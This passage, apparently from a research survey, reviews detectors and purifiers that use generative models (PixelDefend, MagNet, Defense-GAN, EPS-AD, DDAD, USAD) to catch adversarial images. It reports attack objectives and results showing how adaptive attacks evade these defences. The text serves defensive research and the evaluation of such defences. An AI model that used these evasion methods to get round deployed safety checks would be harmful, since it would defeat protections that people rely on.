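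In *PixelDefend*, Song and colleagues argued that adversarial examples lie mainly in low-probability regions "regardless of attack types and targeted models". The first half of the experiment supports this for standard attacks, but the second half shows that it does not hold for all attacks. The third of the four premises behind detection by density is false, because an attack can succeed without moving an image out of the region that the density model scores as normal. The fourth premise may also be false. The adaptive examples could be images that really are probable, or they could lie outside the data distribution in places where PixelCNN's density is too high. The detector misses the attack in either case, and the experiment does not show which one occurred.

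Training PixelCNN separately from the classifier does not prevent an attacker from computing a perturbation against both. The transfer experiments showed that attacks on one kind of model often fail on another, but this only means that a perturbation computed for one model has little effect on the other.

Suppose, as an approximation, that both scores respond linearly to small changes in the pixels and that their weights are independent draws from the same normal distribution. A perturbation computed for the classifier alone has no effect on the density score, on average. A perturbation computed for the sum of the two scores has about 71% (1/√2) of the largest possible effect on each. An attacker who can change thousands of pixel values can usually succeed despite losing the other 29%. Real density models are not linear, so the figure is only a rough guide, but it explains why separate training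 offers so little protection. To obstruct the attacker, changes that help against one model would have to hurt against the other, and separate training gives no reason to expect this.

### Changing the density of any image

The attack on PixelCNN started from natural images, which already have a high density. Pope and colleagues tested whether an attacker can also raise the density of an image unrelated to the training data. They started from images of uniform random noise and changed each pixel value by at most 8 to make the images more probable under Glow.

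One such image reached 4.2 bits per dimension under a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10, where clean test images average 3.4. It still looked like noise to a person. Unperturbed noise scored about 15.8 under the Glow model that Nalisnick and colleagues trained on the same dataset. Pope and colleagues did not attack a classifier, so their result is not a detection rate. But it suggests that the perturbation size usually allowed on CIFAR-10 is enough for an attacker to control the density a flow model assigns to almost any image.

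Pope and colleagues also tried to defend Glow with adversarial training, which trains a model on attacked inputs and is one of the few methods that reliably make classifiers more robust. But training only on attacked images raised the score of clean CIFAR-10 images from 3.4 to 4.7 bits per dimension. Their hybrid version uses equal numbers of clean and attacked images. The table gives average scores, in bits per dimension, under attacks that lower the density as far as possible.

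| Largest change per pixel value | Ordinary Glow | Hybrid Glow |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.4 | 3.6 |
| 1 | 6.3 | 4.7 |
| 2 | 14 | 5.0 |
| 4 | 320 | 5.3 |
| 8 | 2,000,000 | 5.9 |

Hybrid training makes the density far more stable and only slightly worsens results on clean images. This would help against an attacker who wants the detector to reject harmless inputs. It is less clear that it would help against adversarial examples, because there the attacker wants to raise the density, and these averages are for attacks that lower it.

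A more stable density does not necessarily make a better detector. Pope and colleagues show that, for a Gaussian with the same variance in every direction, each round of adversarial training multiplies the variance by a constant and leaves the mean unchanged. A perturbation then changes the log-density less, but the differences between the log-densities of clean images shrink by the same factor, and the order of the images stays the same. A threshold with the same false positive rate would therefore flag the same images as before. In a real flow model the order can change, so a proper test would compare detection rates at a fixed false positive rate.

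### Ten detectors and the warning about MNIST

Other detectors have failed as PixelCNN did. Carlini and Wagner studied ten detection methods and defeated each one with an adaptive attack designed for it. Five of the methods did not increase robustness, three increased it slightly, and two increased it substantially but only on simple datasets. Six of the ten also did much worse than their inventors had believed against a strong attack that was not designed to evade the detector.

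None of the ten detectors that Carlini and Wagner tested uses a generative model of whole images. Some train a second network on adversarial examples, and others apply statistical tests to the pixels or to the classifier's hidden layers. The closest to a generative detector is the kernel density method of Feinman and colleagues, which estimates the density of the classifier's features. Carlini and Wagner measured robustness by the average Euclidean distance from an MNIST image to the nearest adversarial example that also passed the detector.

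| Detector | How it works | Average distance on MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 2.05 |
| Extra class | classifier learns "adversarial" as an eleventh class | 2.26 |
| Second network | separate network learns to spot attacks | 2.31 |
| Dropout | checks whether predictions change when random neurons are switched off | 3.68 |
| Kernel density | checks the density of the features | 3.81 |

On MNIST, the attack on the kernel density detector required each adversarial image's feature density to exceed that of half the training images. It succeeded, but the perturbations had to be 86% larger than without a detector, and at this size people begin to notice them. On CIFAR-10, the detector had already failed against oblivious CW attacks, so no adaptive attack was necessary.

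The attacker did not need the defender's data. The defender built a density estimate from 95% of the training images, and the attacker built another from the remaining 5%. Attacks on the attacker's estimate passed the defender's detector at the same distance.

The dropout detector shows that a weak adaptive attack can make a defence look stronger than it is. Carlini and Wagner first attacked the classifier and detector as a single combined function. This had worked on other detectors, but the dropout detector still caught 60% of the resulting images. They then changed the objective so that each image had to fool many copies of the classifier at once, each with units randomly removed, and the attack succeeded 98% of the time. On CIFAR-10, the detector increased the distance between the original and altered images about fivefold, to 1.1, but the changes remained invisible to people.

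One of the examples behind Carlini and Wagner's warning about MNIST is directly relevant to generative detectors. Hendrycks and Gimpel had found that the last principal components, the directions in which the training images vary least, contribute more to adversarial images than to natural ones. Carlini and Wagner confirmed this on MNIST and traced it to the border of the image. The creators of MNIST placed digits of at most 24 × 24 pixels on a 28 × 28 grid, so most border pixels are almost always zero. The last 74 of the 784 components account for less than 10⁻³⁰ of the variance. A standard attack changes the border pixels too, which makes its images easy to recognise as adversarial. On CIFAR-10, which has no empty border, the difference disappeared.

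Density models and autoencoders trained on MNIST also learn that the image border is empty. This may explain some of the strong results on MNIST, such as Qin and colleagues' 0% undetected rate for PGD. An adaptive attacker can avoid detection this way by leaving the border unchanged. Repeating the oblivious attacks on MNIST with the border pixels held fixed would be a simple check.

### Attacking MagNet without its parameters

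The attacks on PixelCNN used the detector's own parameters, which a defender might hope to keep secret. The 80% accuracy that Meng and Chen reported for MagNet against an informed attacker depended on the attacker not knowing MagNet's parameters.

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, tested the same assumption with a stronger attack. They trained 32 autoencoders of their own, none of which belonged to the defender's 16, and searched for images that fooled all of them together. With Rⱼ for the j-th autoencoder used for cleaning, and Dⱼ for the j-th reconstruction error with threshold τⱼ, the attack minimises

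‖x′ − x‖² + c · Σⱼ ℓ(Rⱼ(x′)) + d · Σⱼ max(Dⱼ(x′) − τⱼ, 0)

Here ℓ is the CW attack's loss, applied to the cleaned image instead of the original, and c and d are weights. The attackers set the thresholds on their copies of the detector to flag 1% of clean images, whereas the real defender flags 0.1%. An image that passes these stricter copies is more likely to pass the defender's detector.

| Dataset | Classifier | Success rate | Average distance |
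|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | undefended | 100% | 1.64 |
| MNIST | with MagNet | 99% | 2.25 |
| CIFAR-10 | undefended | 100% | 0.30 |
| CIFAR-10 | with MagNet | 100% | 0.45 |

These attacks are targeted, so the attacker passed the detector and also chose which wrong label the classifier would give. MagNet increased the distance needed between the original image and the adversarial one by 37% on MNIST and 50% on CIFAR-10. Carlini and Wagner did not tune the attack, and they expect better settings to lower these distances. The published code did not include the CIFAR-10 version of MagNet, so they had to rebuild it from its description, and it may differ slightly from the original.

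MagNet's random choice of autoencoder did not prevent transfer. Autoencoders trained on the same data for the same purpose evidently share enough weaknesses that an attack on many of them also works on others. Carlini and Wagner conclude that, in tests, an attacker without the defender's parameters should build a copy of the whole defence, because attacks computed on an undefended classifier are much weaker. Many of the transfer tests described earlier computed their attacks on an undefended classifier, so they probably underestimate what an attacker who copies the defence could do.

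### Purification and misleading gradients

Purification looked harder to attack than a threshold, although Tramèr's reduction links the two. Song and colleagues argued that an attacker could not realistically compute gradients through PixelDefend, because the signal fades over the long chain of purification steps. Athalye and colleagues call this obstacle an "obfuscated gradient". It stops an attack from finding adversarial examples that still exist. They found it in seven of nine defences accepted at a leading machine learning conference in 2018, including PixelDefend and Defense-GAN. They defeated six of the seven completely and one partially.

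Two groups independently defeated PixelDefend without computing gradients through its purifier. Uesato and colleagues used no gradients. Their attack tries many small random changes to the image and estimates a useful direction from how the whole system's output responds. Athalye and colleagues ran the image through the purifier but ignored the purifier when approximating gradients, reasoning that a purified image differs little from its input. The first attack reduced PixelDefend's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 10% and the second to 9%, both at a budget of about 8/255.

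The close agreement makes it unlikely that either result is due to a quirk of implementation, though Uesato and colleagues modified PixelDefend to purify images by gradient descent instead of pixel by pixel. Gradient descent had not worked for Song and colleagues, but it worked for Uesato and colleagues because their PixelCNN treats pixel values as continuous. The starting accuracy of 75% also makes the defence look stronger than it was, because it was measured on FGSM examples transferred from the undefended classifier. BIM had already lowered accuracy to 46% in *PixelDefend*.

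Purifiers can also add weaknesses. APE-GAN cleans images with a GAN's generator but, unlike the other defences here, learns from FGSM examples. Carlini and Wagner fooled it in every case by attacking the generator and the classifier as one network. The adversarial images were on average 4.3 from the originals before cleaning and 5.8 after it, so the attack had made the generator enlarge the perturbation instead of removing it. Uesato and colleagues reduced the accuracy of another learned purifier, the winner of a 2017 competition on adversarial defence, from 75% to 0% on ImageNet with a perturbation budget of only 2 on the 0 to 255 pixel scale.

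Athalye and colleagues only partially broke Defense-GAN, reducing its accuracy on MNIST to 55%, whereas they fully broke the other six defenses. In principle, an attacker could defeat Defense-GAN completely by choosing an image that the generator can produce exactly and that the classifier mislabels. A perfect search for the nearest generated image would return this image unchanged. Its reconstruction error would be zero, so a detector based on this error would also accept it. Athalye and colleagues report that this attack fails in practice because the real system is imperfect.

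This protection is fragile because a better generator or a more thorough search would bring Defense-GAN closer to the ideal version, which has 0% accuracy according to Athalye and colleagues. The 55% also measures only how well the cleaned MNIST images are classified, with no threshold on reconstruction error, and a stronger attack might lower it further. *Stochastic Substitute Training* (2018) describes an attack that trains substitute models on Defense-GAN's outputs. Because the defence is random, the paper counts the attack as successful only if an image fools it three times in a row. Each query takes so long that the test covered just 15 MNIST images, too few for a reliable success rate. Slow queries are a real obstacle to attackers, but legitimate users have to wait just as long.

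### Adversarial examples drawn from a GAN

The ideal attack on Defense-GAN uses the generator to find images that the defence treats as normal. An attacker can go further and do without an original image. *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models* (Song, Kushman and colleagues, 2018) defines an unrestricted adversarial example as any image that people label correctly and the classifier labels wrongly. This definition has no perturbation budget because the attacker isn't modifying an existing image.

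They trained an AC-GAN, the same kind of class-conditional GAN that Wang and colleagues used for detection. Given a class such as "3", the attack searches for a code z whose generated image satisfies three requirements:

- The classifier under attack gives the image a wrong label.
- The code stays close to a random starting point, which keeps the images varied.
- The GAN's own auxiliary classifier still recognises the image as a 3.

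Five people then labelled each image, and the attack counted as successful only if the majority chose the intended class. The table compares the attack with ordinary perturbations. For the two certified classifiers, the third column gives a proven upper limit on the success rate of perturbations of up to 0.1 on the training images. For the others, it gives the success rate of PGD.

| Classifier | Dataset | Ordinary perturbations | Images from the GAN |
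|---|---|---|---|
| Certified, first method | MNIST | at most 35.0% | 86.6% |
| Certified, second method | MNIST | at most 5.8% | 88.8% |
| Adversarially trained | MNIST | 10.4% | 85.2% |
| Adversarially trained | SVHN | 59.9% | 84.2% |
| Adversarially trained | CelebA (faces) | 20.5% | 91.1% |

The two columns measure different things. The GAN attack aimed for a particular wrong label in the last three rows, which is harder, but it could use any image the generator can produce, which is much easier than staying close to a given one. Song and colleagues stress that the attack does not break the certified defences, since their guarantees cover only small perturbations. The experiment shows that classifiers, even those trained to be robust, make many mistakes on images that a generative model can produce. These mistakes resemble the on-manifold errors that Stutz and colleagues found by changing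 the codes of existing images.

Song and colleagues did not test whether a generative detector would accept these images. A detector that measures the distance to the nearest generated image would probably accept them if its GAN resembled the attacker's. Other detectors might do better. When shown one real and one generated image, people picked out the generated one in 77 to 78% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing, so the images contain visible traces that a good density model might also detect. People picked out perturbed images even more often, in 88 to 93% of cases, when the perturbations were large enough to fool the certified classifiers as often as the generated images did.

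The class-conditional detector of Wang and colleagues might also catch many of these images, because the attack searches for images on which the GAN's auxiliary classifier disagrees with the classifier under attack. An attacker who knew about this detector would have to reverse the third requirement. Comparing two classifiers should work for the same reason. Images that fooled the adversarially trained MNIST network seldom fooled others. An ordinary ResNet labelled 93% of them correctly, and the two certified classifiers labelled 77% and 84% correctly. These figures are again for an attacker who did not try to fool the second model.

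### A related detection task in 2026

Since these studies, diffusion models have replaced GANs and PixelCNN as the leading image generators, and researchers have built reconstruction-based detectors on them. *Fragile Reconstruction* (Jiang, Yi and colleagues, 2026) tested three such detectors against attackers who know how the detectors work. These detectors distinguish AI-generated images from real photographs and have no separate classifier to protect, but they are relevant here because they also depend on reconstruction error. A diffusion model tends to rebuild generated images more accurately than real ones, so a small error suggests that an image is generated.

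The detectors measure this error differently. DIRE compares pixels after a diffusion model turns the image into noise and back. LaRE² measures how well the model predicts noise added to a compressed version of the image. AEROBLADE uses only the autoencoder that compresses the image. It applies a threshold to the error, while the other two train a classifier on it. Jiang and colleagues fitted each detector to four image generators and tested the 12 versions on equal numbers of real and generated images. An attack that changed each pixel by up to 8/255 reduced the accuracy of all 12 to nearly 0% by making them misclassify both real and generated images.

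The length of a diffusion model's computation does not in itself protect against gradient-based attacks. The cycle in DIRE runs a large network for many steps, and Song and colleagues expected that kind of computation to defeat such attacks. Jiang and colleagues nevertheless computed the gradients, using a standard technique that avoids storing every step.

The attacks also worked without access to the detector. When the attacker knew neither the detector's method nor the generator it was trained on, average detector accuracy still fell to between 49 and 52%. Under these transferred attacks, the detectors tended to put every image in the same category rather than guess at random, and either behavior scores about 50% on a balanced test. An attacker with a generated image succeeds against such a detector only if it labels everything real.

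Jiang and colleagues attribute the weakness to the small size of the reconstruction errors. They measured how far the attack shifts a detector's features φ, relative to the size of the features themselves:

ρ = ‖φ(x′) − φ(x)‖ / ‖φ(x)‖

For DIRE, ρ averaged about 0.9, so the change caused by the attack was almost as large as the whole signal. An oblivious attack barely changes the reconstruction error, which made such attacks hard to detect on small images, but a perturbation of the same size can change the error almost completely if the attacker designs it to alter the reconstruction.

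Two common defences gave limited help. Purifying the images with a diffusion model mostly left accuracy on attacked images near 50%. It also removed the differences that the detectors rely on, so accuracy on unattacked images fell to between 51 and 63%. Adversarial training failed for DIRE, whose accuracy under attack stayed between 0 and 3.4%. It worked better for LaRE², which reached 23 to 39% on three of the generators and 90% on the fourth, FLUX, where the attack shifted its features least. Reconstruction errors measured in a compressed representation may therefore be easier to defend than those measured in pixels. It is uncertain whether this carries over to protecting a classifier, where an attacker has to fool two models and the detector has to recognise perturbations instead of generated images.

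## Detectors built on diffusion models

Diffusion models can serve as generative classifiers, like the VAEs in the transfer experiments, or reconstruct images, as in the detectors that Jiang and colleagues attacked. They also provide a score function that a detector can use. The most detailed test of using the score function for detection dates from 2023. Later work by overlapping groups of researchers still compares inputs with a set of clean images but no longer uses a diffusion model.

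### The score function

As noted earlier, the score function is the gradient of the log-density:

s(x) = ∇ₓ log p(x)

The score is a vector with one component for each pixel value. In the earlier example with independent Gaussian pixels, component i is −(xᵢ − μᵢ)/σ². The score therefore points from the image towards the mean, and it gets longer as the image moves away from the mean.

A diffusion model learns this function by estimating the noise z in a noisy version of a clean image x₀:

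xₜ = γₜx₀ + σₜz

The level t determines the amounts of image and noise. The network s_θ receives xₜ and t and learns to output −z/σₜ, by minimising the average of

‖s_θ(xₜ, t) + z/σₜ‖²

The network cannot recover z exactly from xₜ, because many combinations of image and noise produce the same xₜ. Its best prediction is the average of −z/σₜ over those combinations, which equals the score of pₜ, the density of images with that much noise. *PurSAMERE* (2026), a paper on purification, notes that this training is equivalent to minimising the squared error between the network's output and the true score.

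A diffusion model needs training at many noise levels because clean images fill only a thin region of pixel space. Without noise, the network would have no training examples outside that region and could not learn which direction leads back to it. Adding a little noise produces training examples just outside the region, where adversarial examples lie. Generating images from pure noise also requires training at high noise levels, but these hide the fine detail that a detector needs.

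### Thresholding the length of the score

The simplest way to reduce this vector to a single number is to take its length, ‖s(x)‖. *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2025) explains that images in low-probability regions typically have longer scores than those near high-density regions. Yoon, Hwang and Lee (2021), in *Adversarial purification with Score-based generative models*, flag an image if the length exceeds a threshold. In their tests, attacked images usually had longer scores than natural ones, except under joint attacks, which target both the classifier and the score network.

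The length of the score can reveal small perturbations that are hard to detect from the density. Suppose an image has 3,072 independent Gaussian features, and the 307 that represent fine texture have a tenth of the standard deviation of the others. An attack shifts every feature by half the standard deviation of the fine ones, with signs unrelated to the image. This lowers the log-density by about 1.1 standard deviations of its clean values, so a threshold that flags 5% of clean images catches only about 29% of attacked ones. The squared length of the score rises by about 3.1 standard deviations of its clean values, and a threshold with the same false positive rate catches almost 90%.

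The score is more sensitive because it divides each deviation by the feature's variance. The fine features then dominate the score's length, so the ordinary variation of the other 2,765 features no longer hides the attack. However, random noise of the same size would trigger the detector just as often.

A score with a small norm does not guarantee a high density. The score is zero at a peak of the density, but *PurSAMERE* points out that it can also be zero at a saddle point, and that errors in the network can create zeros that the true score does not have. An attacker who knows about the detector can look for such points.

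Detection performance also depends on the noise level at which the network computes the score. In *Detecting Adversarial Data by Probing Multiple Perturbations Using Expected Perturbation Score*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023) tested this on CIFAR-10 with an FGSM attack that limits the Euclidean size of the perturbation. The area under the ROC curve was 0.989 at level 5 of 1,000 but 0.622 at level 100. On ImageNet, the score lengths for clean and attacked images overlapped substantially at every level they examined.

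### The expected perturbation score

Zhang and colleagues therefore combine the scores from many noise levels. Their detector, EPS-AD, processes an image as follows:

1. Make noisy copies of the image at each of the lowest T noise levels, where T is 20 for CIFAR-10 and 50 for ImageNet.
2. Use the diffusion model to compute the score of each copy.
3. Average these vectors to obtain the expected perturbation score (EPS), S(x), which has as many components as the image.
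4. Do the same for a reference set of 500 clean images.
5. Compare the image's EPS with those of the reference set, and flag the image if the difference is too large.

The comparison uses the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a measure of the difference between two sets of points. It requires a kernel k(a, b), a function that measures how similar two points are. A Gaussian kernel, for example, is 1 for identical points and close to 0 for distant ones. For n clean images xᵢ and a test image y,

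MMD² = (1/n²) Σᵢ Σⱼ k(S(xᵢ), S(xⱼ)) − (2/n) Σᵢ k(S(xᵢ), S(y)) + k(S(y), S(y))

The first part is the same for every test image, and the last part is 1 for the kernels used here. Only the middle part varies between test images, so the detector effectively ranks them by the average similarity between their EPS and those of clean images. Unlike the length of the EPS vector, this similarity also depends on its direction.

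Zhang and colleagues prove that a perturbation shifts an image's EPS away from those of clean images if the data follow a Gaussian distribution with the same variance in every direction. The shift is proportional to the perturbation and shrinks as the noise level rises, which is a reason to use low levels. But the proof does not involve a classifier, so it applies equally to harmless changes. In this case the score is also just the image's deviation from the mean, rescaled, so the theorem can't explain why scores should work better than pixels, though the example with fine texture suggests one reason.

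### Detection results

The diffusion models were trained on the same datasets as the classifiers under attack, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. We know of no test of a diffusion-based detector on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST or SVHN, although one may exist. We therefore can't compare the results directly with those of the capsule networks on these three datasets.

Zhang and colleagues used 12 attacks, including FGSM, PGD, BIM, CW and AutoAttack (a standard collection of strong attacks). Each test compared 500 attacked images with 500 clean ones. The table gives the range of the area under the ROC curve across the 12 attacks.

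| Detector | CIFAR-10, ε = 4/255 | ImageNet, ε = 4/255 | ImageNet, ε = 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel density of the classifier's features | 0.83–0.93 | 0.70–0.98 | 0.73–0.86 |
| Length of a single score | 0.97–1.00 | 0.68–0.98 | 0.52–0.57 |
| Length of the EPS | 0.99–1.00 | 0.72–1.00 | 0.55–0.69 |
| EPS-AD | 0.999–1.000 | 1.000 | 0.95–1.00 |

These are the best results on small perturbations among the detectors discussed so far, but the attacks were not designed to evade the detector, and the iterative ones ran for only five steps. Zhang and colleagues do not report false positive rates, but an area under the ROC curve very close to 1 limits how high they can be. If the area is 0.9995, a threshold that catches 95% of attacks flags at most 1% of clean images. An area of 0.95 gives no useful limit on false positives at that detection rate.

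By the definitions given earlier, EPS-AD is a supervised detector rather than a purely generative one, because Zhang and colleagues used attacks to train its kernel. They trained a neural network within the kernel to separate the EPS vectors of 10,000 clean images from those of 20,000 FGSM examples, half of them made under a limit on Euclidean distance. The kernel still generalised well to attacks that were not in its training data.

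The training examples had a budget of 1/255, as in the last column of the table. In that column, the length of the EPS, which needs no trained kernel, is only slightly better than guessing for most attacks. Zhang and colleagues attribute the improvement with EPS-AD to the information in the vector's direction, but training on attacks of exactly this size could also explain it. A test with an untrained Gaussian kernel would help separate the two explanations.

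The diffusion model clearly contributes too. When Zhang and colleagues applied their method to the raw pixels, the area for ImageNet at ε = 4/255 fell from 1.00 to about 0.71. Adding noise to the images before computing the scores mattered much less, improving the area at ε = 1/255 by about 0.02 on average.

The generative model may not have to learn the classifier's data. When Zhang and colleagues used the ImageNet diffusion model to detect attacks on a CIFAR-10 classifier at ε = 2/255, the areas ranged from 0.966 to 0.999, almost the same as the 0.973 to 1.000 with the CIFAR-10 model. EPS-AD therefore seems to rely on properties that photographs in general share, such as the relation between neighbouring pixels, rather than on the distribution of one dataset. This would also explain why it detects small amounts of fine noise so well. The experiments do not include harmless noise as a control,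 so we can't tell how many usable images the detector would reject.

### An adaptive attack on EPS-AD

Zhang and colleagues also tested an attacker with full access to the classifier and the detector. They ran PGD on CIFAR-10 at ε = 4/255 with an objective like the one described earlier, which raises the classifier's loss while lowering MMD². The constant α weights the MMD² term.

| α | Area under the ROC curve |
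|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 |
| 10⁻⁷ | 0.986 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 0.935 |
| 10⁻³ | 0.928 |
| 1 | 0.915 |

As α rose from 0 to 1, the attack's success rate against the classifier fell from 96% to 4%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that images more closely resembling clean data are less able to mislead the classifier.

Poor optimisation could also explain this result. When a classifier is correct and very confident, its loss has almost no gradient. The detector's term can then determine the direction of nearly every step and keep the image from reaching the classifier's decision boundary. The drop in the area at α = 10⁻⁷ suggests that the detector's term strongly influences the attack even at a tiny weight. An attack that alternates between fooling the classifier and evading the detector, like the one Qin and colleagues used, would be a better test. So would a longer attack, since Jiang and colleagues used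 100 steps to defeat their reconstruction-based detectors.

Zhang and colleagues also do not report the undetected rate. At α = 1, at most 4% of the images fool the classifier, so the undetected rate cannot be higher than that. But they report no success rates for α between 0 and 1, where an attacker might find the best compromise.

An attacker can also use a generative model to make perturbations look more natural. *Detecting Adversarial Data using Perturbation Forgery* (2024) reports that such attacks, such as Diff-PGD, are harder for current methods to detect. *USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes EPS-AD as vulnerable to adaptive diffusion-based attacks but does not test it.

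### What purification shows about detection

The history of diffusion-based purification is a reason to be cautious about relying on a single adaptive test. DiffPure (Nie et al., 2022) adds a moderate amount of noise to an image, removes it with a diffusion model and passes the result to the classifier. The noise should mask the adversarial perturbation while leaving the visible content intact.

Early evaluations often used the approximation described earlier, in which the attacker runs the purifier but ignores it when computing gradients. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (2022) argues that attacks on Yoon and colleagues' method don't need this approximation, because an attacker can compute gradients directly through the score network. Yoon and colleagues had reported an accuracy of 69.71% under attack.

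*DDAD* (Zhang, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2025), later retitled *One Stone, Two Birds*, reports results for both kinds of attack. The stronger attack is PGD with gradients averaged over the purifier's random noise, following Lee and Kim's (2023) protocol. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 with the same classifier architecture.

| Purifier | Approximate gradients | PGD with averaged gradients |
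|---|---|---|
| Yoon and colleagues (2021) | 70% | 33% |
| DiffPure (2022) | 81% | 47% |
| Lee and Kim (2023) | 88% | 56% |

The stronger attack lowered measured accuracy by 33 to 37 percentage points. All three purifiers then scored below the best adversarially trained classifier of that architecture in the comparison, which reached 63% under AutoAttack. Like the purifiers, EPS-AD adds random noise and runs a large network many times, so a more careful attack might lower its results too.

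A purifier does not by itself indicate whether an image is adversarial. *Assessing Robustness via Score-Based Adversarial Image Generation* (2023) notes this about its own purifier, which must therefore also preserve the content of unattacked images. But one can build a detector by comparing the classifier's outputs before and after purification, as MagNet does with its autoencoders.

*MDD* (2025) applies this idea to speaker verification, which checks whether a speaker is who they claim to be. The verification system scores a recording before and after a diffusion model purifies it, and the detector flags the recording if the two scores differ by more than a threshold. The threshold is set using only clean recordings, to give a chosen false positive rate.

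### From single images to batches

EPS-AD applies MMD to one image at a time, but the measure was designed to compare two sets of data. *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples* (Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues, 2017) used it on MNIST to distinguish sets of adversarial examples from clean sets. Carlini and Wagner found the test ineffective against their own targeted attack.

In *Maximum Mean Discrepancy Test is Aware of Adversarial Attacks*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2020) argued that the test had failed to detect attacks because of how researchers had applied it. They replaced the Gaussian kernel with one based on a neural network and optimised it to distinguish the two sets. They also corrected for the possibility that adversarial examples in a set might not be independent. With these changes, the test could detect attacks.

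DDAD and USAD continue this work without a diffusion model, so they show what a comparison with clean data can achieve without one but provide no direct evidence about generative detectors.

| | EPS-AD | DDAD | USAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compares | diffusion scores | classifier features | classifier features |
| Tests | single images | batches of 100 | batches, mostly of 10 to 50 |
| Attack examples in training | FGSM | minimum-margin attack | none of the attacks used in the tests |
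| Reported false positive rate | none | none | about 5% of clean batches |
| Adaptive attack | yes | yes, but see below | yes |

All three were tested on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

### DDAD

DDAD measures the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between each batch of incoming images and a batch of clean validation images, using a kernel built on the classifier's features. If the discrepancy is below a threshold, the classifier labels the images directly. Otherwise, a separate network removes noise from the whole batch before the classifier labels it. Zhang, Rubinstein and colleagues trained this denoiser on adversarial examples.

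They justify the design with a bound on the classifier's error:

error on attacked images ≤ error on clean images + d(clean, attacked)

Here d measures the difference between the two distributions. An attacker who makes the attacked images indistinguishable from clean ones as a group cannot raise the error rate. This holds even when every adversarial example looks normal on its own, as in the experiment with concentric spheres, because a batch of only rare errors still differs from a batch of clean data.

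The bound applies to the true distributions, but a detector can only estimate their difference from a limited number of images. The bound also offers little protection if the attacker mixes adversarial examples with clean images. If 1% of the inputs are adversarial, the mixture differs from clean data by at most 0.02 on this measure, which has a maximum of 2, even if every attack succeeds.

On CIFAR-10, DDAD labelled 94% of clean images correctly and 68% of images attacked at ε = 8/255. On ImageNet, the figures were 79% and 54% at ε = 4/255. These are accuracies of the whole system, not detection rates. When fewer than about 30% of the images in a CIFAR-10 batch were adversarial, the detector often accepted the whole batch as clean, so the attacked images reached the classifier without cleaning.

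The adaptive attack on DDAD has a serious weakness. In the paper's algorithm, each step increases the sum of the discrepancy and the classifier's loss, which makes the batch easier to detect. An attacker who wanted to avoid the denoiser would reduce the discrepancy instead. The 68% therefore measures how well the system handles attacks that it mostly detects, rather than attacks designed to pass as clean.

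### USAD

Zhou and colleagues argue that MMD mainly detects shifts in the average of the features, while attacks also change how the features vary. Their method, uncertainty-aware statistical adversarial detection (USAD), combines two other measures:

- Variance discrepancy (VD) compares how widely the features spread within the batch and within a clean reference set.
- Perturbation-based covariance discrepancy (PCD) adds Gaussian noise to each image several times and compares how the features respond.

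USAD weights the two according to how they vary and correlate on clean data. To set the threshold, it pools the batch with the reference images, repeatedly divides them at random into two new sets and recomputes the statistic each time. It flags the batch if the original statistic exceeds 95% of these values. Zhou and colleagues prove that this keeps the false positive rate at or below 5% for clean batches drawn from the same distribution as the reference set. Harmless changes, such as a new camera, can still trigger an alarm.

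The table shows the share of fully adversarial batches that each test detected on CIFAR-10 at ε = 4/255. The adaptive attack raises the classifier's loss while reducing the test's statistic.

| Test | 10 images, PGD | 10 images, adaptive | 50 images, PGD | 50 images, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VD alone | 100% | 19% | 100% | 61% |
| PCD alone | 49% | 39% | 100% | 91% |
| USAD | 100% | 82% | 100% | 100% |

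An earlier MMD test on the classifier's features detected only 29% of the batches of ten under ordinary PGD. VD is the best single measure against PGD but the easiest to evade. The combination withstands the adaptive attack much better than either measure alone. These figures do not include how many of the adaptive images still fooled the classifier, so they cannot be used to calculate undetected rates.

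USAD is much less effective when more of the images in a batch are clean. With ordinary PGD, it detected 90% of 50-image batches that contained 20 adversarial images, but only 35% of those that contained 10. It flagged 3.8% of fully clean batches.

In the earlier example, where 10 of 10,000 inputs are adversarial, USAD would test 200 batches of 50 images. If the attacker spread the adversarial images out so that no batch contained more than one, USAD would probably miss nearly all of them. At a false positive rate of 5%, it would still flag about ten batches, or 500 mostly clean images. Batch tests are therefore better for detecting a large attack than for deciding whether to trust a particular image.
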